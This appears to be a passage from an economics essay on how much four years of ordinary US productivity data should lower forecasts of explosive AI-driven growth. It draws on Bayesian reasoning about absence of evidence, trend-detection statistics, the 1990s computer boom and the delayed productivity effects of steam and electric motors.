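One of the students in the study found a simple way to get these numbers. Each drawer has a 10% chance of holding the letter, so the 20% chance that it is elsewhere is equivalent to two more drawers. That makes ten equally likely places. After four empty drawers, six places remain, four of them in the desk, so the probability that the letter is in the desk is 4/6 and the probability that it is in the next drawer is 1/6.

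So with each empty drawer, the searcher is right to become less confident that the letter is in the desk but more confident that it is in the next drawer. Only 12 of the 61 people in the main experiment saw that the two probabilities move in opposite directions, and none gave a fully correct set of numbers. Many kept one of the starting probabilities fixed, including one who wrote, "The probability that the letter is in the desk is 80%, and that's it!"

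Falk and colleagues then made the problem easier by describing a desk with ten drawers, two of them locked. A third of the people in one group solved it. But when the researchers asked the same people about a late-night bus that might have stopped running, nobody got it right, although the arithmetic was the same. Waiting seems to be harder to reason about than searching, and watching growth statistics is a form of waiting.

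For a forecaster waiting for growth to accelerate, each year is a drawer. Let *L* be the probability they first gave to an acceleration before some deadline, and *q* the part of it that they assigned to years that have now passed without one. If the statistics would certainly have shown an acceleration, the probability that is left is

(*L* − *q*) / (1 − *q*)

Take three forecasters who, at the end of 2022, each gave a 40% chance to an acceleration before their deadline.

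| How the forecaster spread the 40% | *q*, for 2023 to 2026 | Probability after four ordinary years |
|---|---|---|
| Evenly over 2023 to 2030 | 20% | 25% |
| Evenly over 2023 to 2042 | 8% | 35% |
| Mostly late, with a deadline of 2042 | 2% | 39% |

The first forecaster should now think an acceleration by 2030 much less likely than before, yet give 2027 a 6.25% chance, up from 5%. Both changes are correct. The third has barely started to search, because a forecaster who expects long delays leaves the first drawers nearly empty from the beginning. (Moving the deadline after each disappointment is like adding drawers to the desk, and it would keep the probability up for ever.)

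The chance for the next year rises only because the search has a limit. Falk and colleagues also consider an absent-minded professor who forgets which drawers she has opened and so may reopen them. After four failed attempts, the chance that what she is looking for is in the desk has fallen to 70%, and her chance of finding it on the next attempt has fallen from 10% to 8.8%. Economic growth may be more like this if an acceleration depends on a breakthrough that gets no closer with time. Four ordinary years would then be no reason to think that a boom was due.

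A forecaster who sets no deadline can assume that an acceleration has the same unknown chance of starting each year. Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon applied this model in 2012 to the arrival of AI. If the chance of an acceleration were 50% a year, the probability of four years in a row without one would be only 6%. At 10% a year the figure is 66%, at 2% it is 92%, and at 1% it is 96%. The record since 2022 is therefore strong evidence against a 50% rate, weak evidence for 2% over 10%, and almost useless for choosing between 2% and 1%.

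Finding nothing in a careless search is also weaker evidence than finding nothing in a thorough one. If the searcher had only a 50% chance of noticing the letter in the right drawer, finding nothing in four drawers would lower the probability that the letter is in the desk to 75% instead of 67%.

### Strevens on objective evidence

Strevens accepts the proof that a failed search is evidence, but he doubts that science should use this kind of evidence, because people cannot agree on how strong it is. The chance of finding no fossil of a creature that existed depends on where it lived, how its remains decayed and where the expedition dug. Scientists have to judge these background assumptions for themselves, and their judgments will differ.

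The same problem arises with growth. Suppose two people both give explosive growth a 30% chance and accept the likelihoods in the three-hypothesis example, but disagree about how long AI takes to affect productivity. One thinks that if explosive growth is coming, there is a 90% chance of signs by 2026. The other puts that chance at 10%. After seeing the same ordinary data, the first should fall to 7.5% and the second only to 27%.

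Finding evidence would be easier to interpret than failing to find it. In the fossil example, a find raised the odds tenfold however hard fossils are to discover, because that difficulty affected both hypotheses equally and cancelled out. The difficulty does not cancel out when the expedition finds nothing. Similarly, a year of 30% growth would persuade almost everyone, whatever they believed about delays, because a forecast of modest growth gives it practically no chance, while an ordinary year would leave them still arguing about delays.

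Strevens offers this as an interpretation of what statisticians mean by the slogan, and he admits that it may go too far. It implies that a fruitless search is scientific evidence against something's existence only if the search has covered every possible place. For a forecast of explosive growth by 2030, the search will be complete in 2031, when everyone will be able to see whether the growth happened. Before then, a forecaster who publishes probabilities for each year has already determined how much each year of ordinary growth should count against the forecast. Strevens's objection applies much more strongly to a forecast that AI will transform the economy at some unspecified time.

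He also thinks agreement about direction is worthless without agreement about size, but rough agreement about size is often enough. The two people above differ by almost 20 points, yet both can reject the claim that the data have made explosive growth more likely and the claim that the data have ruled it out.

### Brewer on evidence that nobody expected to find

Brewer thinks the probabilistic account gives too little weight to the absence of evidence in some sciences. His example is the dispute over when plate tectonics began, for which proposed dates differ by billions of years. Some geologists think certain rocks, such as blueschist, form only where one plate slides beneath another. These rocks first appear in the geological record within the last billion years or so, and the geologist Robert Stern infers that the present episode of plate tectonics began no earlier than that.

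Traces of events that old rarely survive, so their absence should hardly matter on the probabilistic account. Brewer argues that geologists should still treat the absence as evidence, because doing so leads to useful research. Stern's opponents have to explain why the rocks are missing. Erosion may have destroyed them, or a hotter Earth may have recycled its crust faster, and geologists can investigate both ideas.

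Economists could benefit in the same way from treating ordinary productivity data as a challenge to forecasts of explosive growth. Anyone who still expects such growth would then have to state how long the delay should be, or which gains the statistics miss, so that other people can check. Otherwise, they could keep giving the vague excuse that it takes time.

A good reason to investigate a hypothesis is not always a reason to believe it. Brewer tries to connect the two by pointing out that Bayesians already treat a probability as a willingness to act as if something were true. But a geologist may spend a month testing an idea they think has a 5% chance of being right, because the test is cheap and success would be important, and still refuse to bet on it at even odds.

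Stern's own argument also fits the probabilistic account better than Brewer allows. Stern points out that other traces of plate tectonics survive from about two billion years ago, and blueschist from more recent times, so traces from the period in between should have survived too. If he is right, the missing rocks were more likely to turn up than they first seemed, and their absence changes the odds more.

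A similar argument can be made about productivity. Official statistics recorded the boom of 1995 to 2004, so they would probably record a boom of the same size now. As with the rocks, this assumes that conditions have not changed, and someone could reply that AI's output is harder to measure than that of earlier computers. Evidence for that reply would make ordinary data more likely during a real boom, and so weaken the case that no boom is happening.

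### Likelihoods for something that has never happened

No economy has grown explosively because of AI, so nobody can use past cases to measure how often the early years looked ordinary. The 10% and 90% in the three-hypothesis example are therefore guesses, and a critic may reasonably question an answer based on them.

When the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts to forecast economic growth under slow, moderate and rapid AI progress, their forecasts differed even for the same scenario. Their disagreement about the long run was mostly about what very capable AI would do to the economy, and less about how soon it would arrive. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) attributes the huge range of growth forecasts largely to disagreement over whether AI will match people's general abilities, but this doesn't explain why people who expect the same AI still expect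 different growth.

The same survey shows that people can give usable answers about situations with no precedent. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks by 2030. Morningstar's *AI Isn’t the Boom, or the Bust, Many Expect* reports that the median economist forecast growth of 3.3% a year by 2030 in that scenario, and AI experts 3.7%. In the slow scenario, the median economist forecast 2%. People with those views should expect fairly ordinary data in 2026 under either scenario, so seeing it should change their minds very little. Their forecasts fall far short of explosive growth, so we can't use them to estimate how likely such data would be if explosive growth were coming. But researchers could ask people who expect 30% growth by some date what productivity figures they would expect in the years before it.

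In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues tried a version of this for a different forecast, the risk of human extinction from AI. They interviewed 21 AI specialists and three highly accurate general forecasters to find nearer-term questions whose answers would change the interviewees' views of that risk. Eight accurate forecasters then estimated how much they would learn from each answer. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the resulting questions about events by 2030 were on average nine times as informative as popular AI questions from two forecasting websites.

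In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, people who were worried about AI said they would be less worried if years of progress passed without AI showing a particular set of dangerous abilities. Such estimates are still opinions, and eight people is a small group. The estimates are useful mainly because people make them before they know the answer, when they have less reason to choose a likelihood that protects their forecast.

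Anyone who says the 2026 data are uninformative about explosive growth is still estimating the likelihoods, even if they give no numbers, because the data are uninformative only if they were equally probable with and without such growth.

A forecaster can often work with a range for how likely the data were under explosive growth. Suppose they start with a 30% chance of explosive growth and accept that ordinary data had a 95% chance under modest growth. If they put the chance of such data under explosive growth, at whatever date, somewhere between 50% and 95%, they should end up between 18% and 30%. A sceptic who thinks the data should cut that 30% to 5% has to believe that ordinary data had no more than about a 12% chance under explosive growth. With the likelihoods used earlier, that would mean putting almost all of the original 30% on an explosion with clear signs by 2026.

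## How soon productivity data can reveal a change in trend

The probability of seeing ordinary productivity data under a given growth forecast depends partly on how big a change in growth has to be, and how long it has to last, before anyone can tell it from the usual ups and downs. Forecasters don't have to guess this part, because economists can estimate it from almost 80 years of US productivity figures. Those figures are a very poor test of a gain of half a percentage point but an excellent test of growth of 30%.

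### Why the trend is hard to see

Trend growth is what remains of the growth rate after removing temporary swings. It can't be observed directly, and the swings are large. US output per hour has grown by a little over 2% a year since the Second World War, yet Kahn and Rich, in *Tracking Productivity in Real Time*, found that annualised growth was either above 5% or below zero in 43% of quarters between 1947 and 2006. Productivity growth usually drops at the start of a recession and jumps when the recovery begins, whatever is happening to technology.

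Yearly figures are steadier, but the standard deviation of annual growth (roughly, its typical distance from the average) is still about 1.5 percentage points, according to *Data-Driven Learning About Trend Productivity Growth* (Goto, Jacobs and van Norden, 2025). The biggest post-war changes in the trend were about the same size. *Learning and Shifts in Long-Run Productivity Growth* (Edge, Laubach and Williams, 2004) traces the trend's fall from about 3% in the mid-1960s to 1.5% in the 1970s and its return to nearly 3% around 2000. A single year of strong growth therefore can't be distinguished from the first year of a boom.

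The figures also arrive late and then change. *How large are long-term revisions to estimates of U.S. labor productivity growth?* (Glaser, Meyer and colleagues, 2024) explains why. The Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes its first estimate within 40 days of the end of a quarter, before many of the underlying data exist. Statisticians fill the gaps with projections and with stand-ins such as how cold the weather was, and replace these as fuller data come in. Later they may also change their methods or what they count as output.

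For quarters from 2000 to 2015, estimates of annualised growth changed by an average of 1.64 percentage points, up or down, in the five years after they were first published, and hardly at all after that. Estimates of growth over a whole year change less, because annualising a quarter's growth multiplies any error by about four. The net revision was slightly downward, by 0.3 points, so past revisions give no reason to expect that future ones will reveal an AI boom that the first estimates missed.

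### A rule for updating an estimate of the trend

Edge and colleagues describe the forecaster's problem with a simple model. Each year's growth is the trend plus a temporary swing, and the trend itself drifts a little from year to year. The forecaster sees only the total. If the model is right, the best way to estimate the trend is to apply this rule every year:

new estimate = old estimate + gain × (latest growth − old estimate)

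The rule is a simple case of the Kalman filter, a standard method for following a moving quantity through noisy measurements. The gain is the share of each surprise that the forecaster treats as lasting. It depends on φ, the variance of the yearly changes in trend divided by the variance of the temporary swings:

gain = (φ/2) × (−1 + √(1 + 4/φ))

Edge and colleagues use a gain of 0.115 a year, based on earlier estimates from US output data. That corresponds to a φ of about 0.015, so a typical yearly change in the trend is about an eighth the size of a typical temporary swing.

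Suppose trend growth rises from 1.5% to 2.5%, and growth is then 2.5% every year. In the first year, growth exceeds the forecaster's estimate by one percentage point, so the forecaster raises the estimate by 0.115 points, to 1.615%. In the second year the gap is 0.885 points, and the estimate rises to 1.717%. The forecaster closes 11.5% of the remaining gap each year, so after *n* years the estimate reflects a fraction 1 − 0.885ⁿ of the rise. Actual growth would vary from year to year, but these figures would still hold on average.

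| Years since the rise | Estimated trend | Share of the rise recognised | With a gain of 0.08 | With a gain of 0.22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6% | 12% | 8% | 22% |
| 3 | 1.8% | 31% | 22% | 53% |
| 5 | 2.0% | 46% | 34% | 71% |
| 10 | 2.2% | 71% | 57% | 92% |

The last two columns use the alternative gains that Edge and colleagues consider, because estimates of the gain are very imprecise. A higher gain puts more weight on recent years, so the forecaster learns faster but also reacts more to noise and sees more false booms. With yearly swings of 1.5 points and a trend that never changes, the forecaster's estimate would still vary around the true trend with a standard deviation of 0.37 points at a gain of 0.115 and 0.53 points at a gain of 0.22.

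This rule uses only past productivity figures, yet it closely matches the published forecasts of the 1970s and 1990s. According to Kishor's *Can Professional Forecasters See Productivity Revolutions Coming?*, the median forecast of productivity growth over the next ten years in the Philadelphia Fed's Survey of Professional Forecasters rose from 1.3% in 2023 to 1.8% in early 2026. Starting from 1.5% at the end of 2019 and applying the rule to six years of 2.2% growth gives 1.9%. The survey forecast moved less smoothly but ended up close to that figure. Today's cautious forecast is therefore weak evidence that forecasters have studied AI and found its effects to be modest, since they may mostly have been extrapolating.

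The rule fails for very large changes. If growth jumped to 30% for a year, a forecaster who had put trend growth at 1.5% and followed the rule would raise that estimate to only 4.8%, an absurdly low figure. The model treats most of the jump as a temporary swing because it assumes that the trend moves slowly, but no temporary swing has ever come near that size.

### How large a rise the figures can detect

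A rougher calculation covers small and large changes alike. Assume that growth swings by 1.5 points a year, that each year's swing is independent of the others, and that everyone knows the old average. The average of *n* years of growth then has a standard error, or typical chance error, of 1.5/√*n*. By a common standard, growth has clearly risen if the new average is at least two standard errors above the old one, which would happen by luck only about 2% of the time. If the true rise is *d* points, it equals two standard errors after

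*n* = (2 × 1.5 / *d*)² years

The last column of the next table gives the detection power after four years, which is about how long ChatGPT has been available.

| Rise in trend growth, in points | Comparable to | Years to stand two standard errors clear | Detection power after four years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.07 | Acemoglu's forecast | about 1,800 | 3% |
| 0.7 | US improvement since late 2019 | 18 | 14% |
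| 1.5 | Goldman Sachs' forecast | 4 | 50% |
| 5 | Low end of what some enthusiasts expect | under 1 | over 99% |
| 28 | Growth of 30% instead of 2% | under 1 | over 99% |

Because the rise is squared, a gain half as large takes four times as long to detect. By the same arithmetic, if the weather typically changes the heating bill of the family with the insulated loft by 15% from one winter to the next, they would need 225 winters to confirm a 2% saving. They would notice a halved bill in the first winter.

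The waiting times are also too short to detect a rise reliably. When the true rise equals two standard errors, random variation leaves the measured rise below the threshold half the time. An 80% chance of passing the test requires waiting about twice as long, or 37 years for a rise of 0.7 points and eight years for a rise of 1.5 points.

These waits are also too short because they assume that yearly swings are independent and that the old average is known exactly. Goto and colleagues estimate that about 40% of one year's temporary departure from trend carries over into the next, which roughly doubles the longer waits again. The old average is also uncertain. US productivity grew by 1.5% a year over the 12 years of the last business cycle, but with yearly swings of 1.5 points, a 12-year average has a standard error of 0.43 points. Allowing for uncertainty in both the old and new averages,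 the improvement of 0.7 points since late 2019 is only about one standard error. Even if the improvement continued forever, it would be expected to remain less than two standard errors above the average for those 12 years.

Detection may have become easier because productivity growth became less volatile. Kahn and Rich (2003), in *Tracking the New Economy*, found that the standard deviation of quarterly growth fell from 4.2 points before 1974 to 2.5 points after 1995. If yearly swings were now one point instead of 1.5, the 18-year wait would fall to eight years. However, the pandemic brought back some large swings.

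None of these corrections would matter if growth were explosive. A quarter with annualised growth of 30% would be about seven standard deviations above average, even by the higher volatility of the whole post-war period. An ordinary revision would be far too small to erase that growth, so economists would know within about 40 days of the quarter's end that something extraordinary had happened.

The more likely a test is to detect a real rise in trend growth, the more a null result should lower someone's confidence that a rise has occurred. Someone who gives even odds to a rise that began four years ago should stay close to even odds after a null result if the test had little chance of detecting that rise.

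| Size of the supposed rise | Chance of finding nothing if it happened | Probability that it happened, after finding nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 points | 86% | 47% |
| 1.5 points | 50% | 34% |
| 5 points | under 1% | close to 0 |

Four years of ordinary productivity growth should therefore barely count against the claim that AI has added 0.7 percentage points to growth, but should nearly rule out the claim that it has already added five. This calculation assumes the whole rise arrives at once. If growth accelerated gradually towards 30%, its first few years could look like the smaller rises in these tables.

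### The boom that forecasters missed

US productivity growth rose by more than a percentage point in the second half of the 1990s, which economists now mostly credit to computers and the internet. Forecasters did not clearly recognise the change until about five years after it began. The next table shows the forecasts of long-run productivity growth that Edge and colleagues collected from the Congressional Budget Office, the president's Council of Economic Advisers and the Survey of Professional Forecasters, all published early in the year.

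| Forecast of long-run growth, % a year | 1995 | 1997 | 1999 | 2000 | 2001 | 2004 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Congressional Budget Office | 1.3 | 1.2 | 1.8 | 2.3 | 2.7 | 2.2 |
| Council of Economic Advisers | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.3 | 2.0 | 2.3 | 2.1 |
| Survey of Professional Forecasters (mean) | 1.6 | 1.4 | 1.7 | 2.4 | 2.5 | 2.6 |

The figures available in early 1997 showed no boom, so it would be unfair to call the forecasters slow. *A Retrospective Look at the U.S. Productivity Growth Resurgence* (Jorgenson, Ho and Stiroh, 2007) reviews the official releases of the time. In February 1997 the Bureau of Labor Statistics reported that productivity had grown by 0.8% in 1996, and by an average of only 0.7% a year over the previous decade. A survey then showed that hours worked had grown more slowly than the bureau thought. Within a year the bureau had raised its figure for 1996 to 1.9%, and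 further changes to data and methods later raised it to 2.7%.

At the end of 1999, US statisticians also began to count software as investment, which raised measured output for earlier years. Forecasts jumped a few weeks later. Kishor points out that the professional forecasters' earlier forecast of 1.5% had been optimistic given the data published at the time, even though growth over the following decade turned out to be between 2.1% and 2.7%.

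Data revisions only partly explain why forecasters were slow to see the productivity boom. In early 1997, the updating rule gave a trend of 1.0% on the figures then available. Edge and colleagues reran it on the figures as revised by 2004 and got 1.7% for the same date. But even on the revised figures, the estimate rose only from 1.7% in 1995 to 2.0% by 2001. Perfect data would have spared forecasters a misleading dip in the mid-1990s, but ordinary swings in growth would still have hidden most of the boom.

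In the 1990s, Alan Greenspan, then chairman of the Federal Reserve, correctly judged that a revolution in productivity was under way, even though the national figures showed little gain. *Productivity Measurement and Monetary Policymaking During the 1990s* (Anderson and Kliesen, 2005) describes a dispute among the officials who set US interest rates, some of whom feared that the economy was overheating. Greenspan put little trust in the national figures, relied on data for individual industries, and argued that the Fed should not raise rates too early. His method is risky because many industries mainly supply other industries, so their gains do not show up directly in GDP.

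After being too pessimistic in 1997, forecasters became too optimistic. By 2004, just as the boom was ending, they had raised their median forecast for productivity growth to 2.5%. Kishor puts growth over the following decade at 1.3%. More detailed analysis did not prevent the error. Jorgenson and colleagues broke growth down into its sources, accounted for the shrinking contribution of information technology, and still forecast in 2007 that productivity would grow by about 2.5% a year for the next decade. It grew by 1.5% a year from late 2007 to late 2019.

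The slowdown that economists now date to about 1973 was just as hard to recognise at the time. The Council of Economic Advisers put trend growth at 2.8% in 1970 and lowered its estimate to 2.4% in 1974, 2.1% in 1977 and 1.5% in 1979. Kahn and Rich report a widespread view that the delay in recognising it led policymakers to set interest rates too low, which contributed to the double-digit inflation that followed.

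People who expect AI to transform the economy often cite the 1990s, and the comparison partly supports them. Ordinary productivity figures in 2026 are compatible with a boom of one or two percentage points that began a few years ago, but not with explosive growth that the data have missed. Revisions added 1.9 points to growth for 1996, and they would have to be about 15 times as large to raise growth from 2% to 30%.

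The comparison also leaves out the years when the pessimists were right. In 1993 the economist Paul Krugman considered whether the benefits of new technology were just late, but said he was more worried that productivity growth would fall. He looks wrong now because productivity growth rose after 1995. But the revised figures still show slow growth from 1973 to 1995, so anyone in the 1980s who concluded from the official data that computers had not yet produced a boom was correct. A weak figure may later turn out to have been too low, but it usually reflects weak growth.

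The productivity slowdown after 2004 should worry optimists more. If AI raises US productivity growth to 3% for several years, forecasters will probably be late to notice, and the faster growth may be almost over by the time they agree that the trend has risen. Several strong years would be good evidence that AI had raised productivity, but much weaker evidence that growth would stay high, let alone keep accelerating.

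### Adding pay and consumption, and waiting

Productivity data alone take a long time to reveal a change in trend, so Kahn and Rich added two other series, pay per hour and consumer spending per hour worked. According to standard growth theory, both should grow at the same rate as output per hour in the long run, because pay and consumer spending are fairly steady shares of output. Since the temporary swings in the three series partly differ, a rise in all three is less likely to be noise than a rise in productivity alone.

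Kahn and Rich's statistical model assumes that the economy switches between a regime of high productivity growth, at about 2.9% a year, and one of low growth, at about 1.3%. Using only productivity and hours worked, the model still gave about even odds in 2002 that the US was in the high regime. With pay and consumption included, the probability of the high regime passed 90% on data up to early 1999. That test used revised figures, so they later repeated it with the figures available at each date. The model would still have detected the boom within two years of its start, which they now estimate was in 1997.

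The larger model was faster but gave more false alarms. It put the probability that high growth had returned at 72% in 1977, 82% in 1986 and 67% in 1992, but all three estimates fell to 10% or less once later data were included. Kahn and Rich defend the model by showing that it forecast productivity growth a quarter and a year ahead more accurately than the smaller one did.

The model did less well at the end of the boom. In mid-2005 pay growth appeared to slow, and the model began to indicate a return to low growth. Growth had in fact slowed, but statisticians then revised pay upwards, which led the model to indicate high growth again by November 2006.

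This method is also hard to use for detecting the effects of AI, because it assumes that pay keeps up with productivity. If AI replaced labour on a large scale, as Erdil and Besiroglu's argument for explosive growth requires, output per hour could rise much faster than pay. Weak pay would then lower the model's estimate of trend growth just when the trend was rising fastest.

Goto and colleagues find that waiting for more information is more useful than correcting the data. They start with the uncertainty about a year's trend growth in output per hour before any figures for that year exist, then calculate how much of that uncertainty remains as information arrives.

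| Information available | Uncertainty remaining (variance) |
|---|---|
| First estimate for the year | 81% |
| All revisions to that year's figures | 67% |
| Twelve years of later data | 26% |

Variance is the square of the typical error, so after those 12 years the typical error is still about half its initial size. Their estimates of the trend using only the data available at the time tend to show turning points a few years late and sometimes show false ones around recessions. The estimates change little after about five years.

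The Congressional Budget Office's estimates for 2010 show how later data can change the interpretation of an old productivity figure. The office first estimated trend growth in total factor productivity (TFP) for 2010 at 1.2%, then lowered the estimate to 0.6%, and in 2021 raised it to 3.0%. The official figure for actual TFP growth in 2010 stayed close to 3% throughout. The office revised its trend estimates because it reassessed how much of that growth was a temporary recovery from the financial crisis.

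If the same pattern holds now, economists will not have a settled estimate of trend productivity growth in 2026 until about 2031. That estimate will depend more on how fast productivity grows between 2026 and 2031 than on any correction to the 2026 figures.

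## Delays between past inventions and measured growth

Steam engines, electric motors and computers all took decades to have their greatest effect on economic growth, and people who expect an AI boom often cite these delays to explain why it has not arrived. The delays had different causes, some of which support this explanation much more than others.

Economic historians measure a technology's effect with growth accounting, which divides growth among its sources. In the next table, the contributions for steam come from *Steam as a General Purpose Technology* (Crafts, 2003), and those for the other two technologies come from *The Solow Productivity Paradox in Historical Perspective* (Crafts, 2001).

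| Technology | Start | Peak | Points added to annual growth at the peak | Main causes of the delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steam, Britain | 1769, Watt's patent | 1850–1870 | 0.38 | Early engines burned too much coal to beat water power |
| Electricity, US | 1882, Edison first sells power | 1919–1929 | 0.98 | Expensive power, and factories built around steam |
| Computers and communications, US | 1971, first microprocessor | 1996–2000 | 1.86 | Small share of all equipment, and slow reorganisation of offices |

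The steam figure measures growth in output per worker and the other two measure growth in total output, so the three are only roughly comparable. All three figures also include everything the new machines contributed, without subtracting what people would have gained by investing in something else.

A new technology can't add much to growth while it is still a tiny part of the economy, unless it also makes other equipment and workers more productive. In growth accounting, new equipment adds to growth roughly its share of national income multiplied by the growth rate of its stock. Between 1760 and 1800, British steam power per worker grew by 4.3% a year, but income from steam engines was only 0.1% of national income, so the extra engines added about 0.004 percentage points to annual growth. In the late 1990s, income from computer hardware was 1.8% of US income and the stock of hardware grew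 by almost 36% a year, which added about 0.65 points.

### Steam and computers

Steam power spread slowly mainly because the early engines were inefficient. Watt's engine needed 12.5 pounds of coal to do work that the high-pressure engines of the mid-19th century did with five. Water power stayed cheaper for many purposes, so a mill owner in 1800 often had good reason to keep a water wheel. Steam did not supply as much of Britain's power as water until 1830. High-pressure engines needed stronger boilers, which became economic for textile mills only in the 1840s. The yearly cost of a unit of steam power in a Lancashire mill fell from about £20 in 1830 to £8 in 1870.

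The length of the delay also depends on where the count starts. Railways supplied 0.26 of the 0.38 points that steam added at its peak, and the first major British railway opened in 1830, so the delay is 80 years from Watt's patent but only 20 from the railway. For AI, the count could start with the neural networks that began winning image-recognition contests in 2012, the design behind today's language models in 2017, or ChatGPT in 2022. Extrapolating the table's shrinking delays to AI can therefore give widely different dates, depending on the start chosen.

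In 1987 the economist Robert Solow made the best-known complaint about missing productivity gains, writing that "you can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics". In *The Dynamo and the Computer*, the economic historian David (1990) replied that people could have said the same of electric dynamos in 1900, two decades before electricity's productivity boom. When US productivity growth rose in the late 1990s, David's comparison seemed right.

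However, computers were already adding to measured growth when Solow complained. Crafts estimates that computers and communications equipment added 0.69 percentage points a year to US growth between 1974 and 1990, more than steam ever added in Britain. Few people noticed because growth from other sources had fallen sharply. *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth* (David 2000) gives estimates in which total factor productivity (TFP) growth fell from about 1.4% a year before 1966 to 0.04% a year between 1966 and 1989. Crafts thinks the real puzzle is why economists expected so much from computers so soon.

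The table understates the uncertainty about how much computers eventually added to growth. Crafts also cites an estimate that uses a broader definition of income and gives 1.07 points for 1995 to 1998, compared with 1.86 for the late 1990s.

### One large motor or many small ones

The electric motor best fits the idea of a good technology held back by slow reorganisation. Devine (1983), in *From Shafts to Wires*, follows the change through the engineering journals of the time.

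In a steam-powered factory, one engine turned long iron shafts that hung from the ceiling. Leather belts connected these to shorter shafts, and more belts ran from those down to the machines. All the shafts turned from morning to night, regardless of how many machines were in use. Machines had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts, even if that didn't suit the order of the work. A broken shaft could stop all the machines in a room.

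The earliest way to electrify such a factory was to replace the steam engine with a large electric motor and keep the shafts and belts. In a textile mill at Taftville, Connecticut, a single motor drove 1,200 looms. Because the machines stayed in place and ran as before, the factory could gain only from cheaper power. But driving the machinery accounted for less than a tenth of production costs, and probably closer to a twentieth. Fuel alone accounted for between 0.5% and 3%.

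Factories next divided their machines into groups, each with its own motor and short shaft, so that they could switch off idle groups. This typically saved 20% to 25% of the coal. Even in a factory with high fuel costs, where fuel made up 3% of total costs, a 25% saving cut total costs by only 0.75%. Replacing the steam engine and changing nothing else would usually have saved less.

Some manufacturers then gave each machine its own motor, which engineers called unit drive. It was a strange way to save money on power. Each motor had to be large enough for its machine's heaviest load, so a factory often needed five to seven times as much motor capacity as with group drive, and usually paid somewhat more for its equipment. The gains came from what the factory could do once the shafts were gone:

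- Machines could stand in the order in which the work passed between them, so workers spent less time carrying things about.
- With no shafts and belts overhead, cranes could move heavy pieces anywhere in the building, and the rooms were lighter and cleaner.
- Machines ran at steadier speeds, a fault stopped one machine instead of a roomful, and the factory could expand without halting production.

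In 1901 the engineer Francis Crocker summarised reports from manufacturers whose output had often risen by 20% to 30% with the same floor space, machinery and workers. A rise of 25% means each item takes 20% less labour and equipment to make, compared with a saving of less than 1% from cheaper power. Crocker had co-founded a company that made electric motors, and firms with disappointing results were less likely to report them, so the typical gain was probably smaller. Even half that gain would have been many times the saving from cheaper power.

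Although manufacturers knew this in 1901, the boom did not come until the 1920s, partly because few owners would scrap a factory that still worked. A shoe factory in Maine was still turning its old shafts with an electric motor in 1962. Toolmakers had also designed machine tools for belts and took decades to redesign them for motors. And electricity was not cheap or widely available until power companies built large stations and networks. Factories bought the power for 36% of their motor capacity in 1909 and 57% in 1919.

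The delay ended with a large and broad rise in productivity. In *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, David and Wright (1999) report that TFP in US manufacturing grew by less than 1% a year for about three decades, then by more than 5% a year from 1919 to 1929. Growth accelerated in 13 of the 14 main industry groups. Crafts attributes about 0.7 points of electricity's 0.98-point contribution in that decade to the reorganisation that unit drive made possible.

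David and Wright give nearly equal weight to electricity and the end of mass immigration from Europe in explaining the boom. After mass immigration ended, the real hourly wage of industrial workers was 50% to 70% higher than a decade earlier, and employers became choosier about whom they hired and kept workers for longer. Cheap power and a strong market for new factories also helped. If one of these had been missing, the boom might have been smaller or later, so nobody in 1900 could have predicted its timing just from how good electric motors were.

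### Adoption lag and implementation lag

An adoption lag is the time between a technology becoming available and coming into wide use. An implementation lag is the time between adopting the technology and getting more output from it. A factory that bought an electric motor in 1895 to turn its old shafts, and was rebuilt in 1922 to give each machine its own motor, had an implementation lag of 27 years. Statistics on the spread of motors would have counted it as electrified from 1895.

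The best international evidence is on how long countries take to adopt new technologies. Comin and Hobijn (2008), in *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, studied 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries and found that countries adopted them on average 47 years after their invention, with a standard deviation of 39 years. Newer technologies spread faster than older ones, a trend that began long before computers.

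Fink, Menéndez and Raffo (2026), in *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, extended this work to 31 technologies, including recent digital ones, in 139 countries. They found an average lag of 41 years, which falls from 50 years for technologies invented before 1950 to 15 years for those invented after 2000. Some of this fall may not be real, because a technology invented in 2005 has not had time to show a lag of 50 years. But lags were already falling in the older data, so some of the fall is probably real.

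Both studies measure how long it takes for a technology to be first used in a country, which happens before wide use, and both include many poor countries that new technologies reach late. The 47-year average is therefore not an estimate of how long the United States will take to absorb AI. Measured by first use, AI has hardly any lag, since chatbots reached most of the world within months of their release. But a shorter adoption lag does not mean that the implementation lag has shrunk, because neither study measures the implementation lag.

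### How far AI has spread

Late-2026 surveys show that many American workplaces use AI, but few use it heavily. According to Census Bureau figures that Fortune reported in *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026), a quarter of US businesses use AI, as do more than 60% of computing and publishing firms. Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (2026) found that 53% of US employees use AI at work at least a few times a year, but only 16% use it every day.

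Electric motors took much longer to reach a quarter of their market. They provided less than 5% of the power capacity for driving factory machinery in 1899, 16 years after a factory first used one, and about 25% in 1909. They passed 50% in 1919 and reached 78% in 1929. But these are shares of power, while the Census Bureau counts firms that use AI. A company with 500 employees can count as an AI user because its marketing department drafts emails with a chatbot. By the same measure, a factory with one electric fan could have counted as electrified. Gallup's 16% comes closer to measuring how much work involves AI, but even daily users may do most of their work without it.

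In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, 37% of companies reported any effect of AI on operating profit, and that share has stopped rising. It is higher than the Census Bureau's share of firms that use AI at all because McKinsey's respondents lean towards large companies, while most US businesses are small. We would expect a flat share if many firms have adopted AI without reorganising their work, as factories once replaced the steam engine but left the shafts in place, but also if AI's benefits were modest. We can't tell from the survey which explanation is right, because a firm halfway through a successful reorganisation looks much like one that is making no progress.

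### What three successes can show

Steam, electricity and computers serve as examples of delayed growth because they eventually succeeded. Periods of little measured productivity growth preceded their booms, but technologies that never caused a boom had such periods too. David recalls that the atomic age began with promises of "power too cheap to meter". Many countries built nuclear plants, and no productivity boom followed. David expected computers to raise productivity, but he warned that a good result from such a transition was not guaranteed, since firms can spend years on methods they later abandon.

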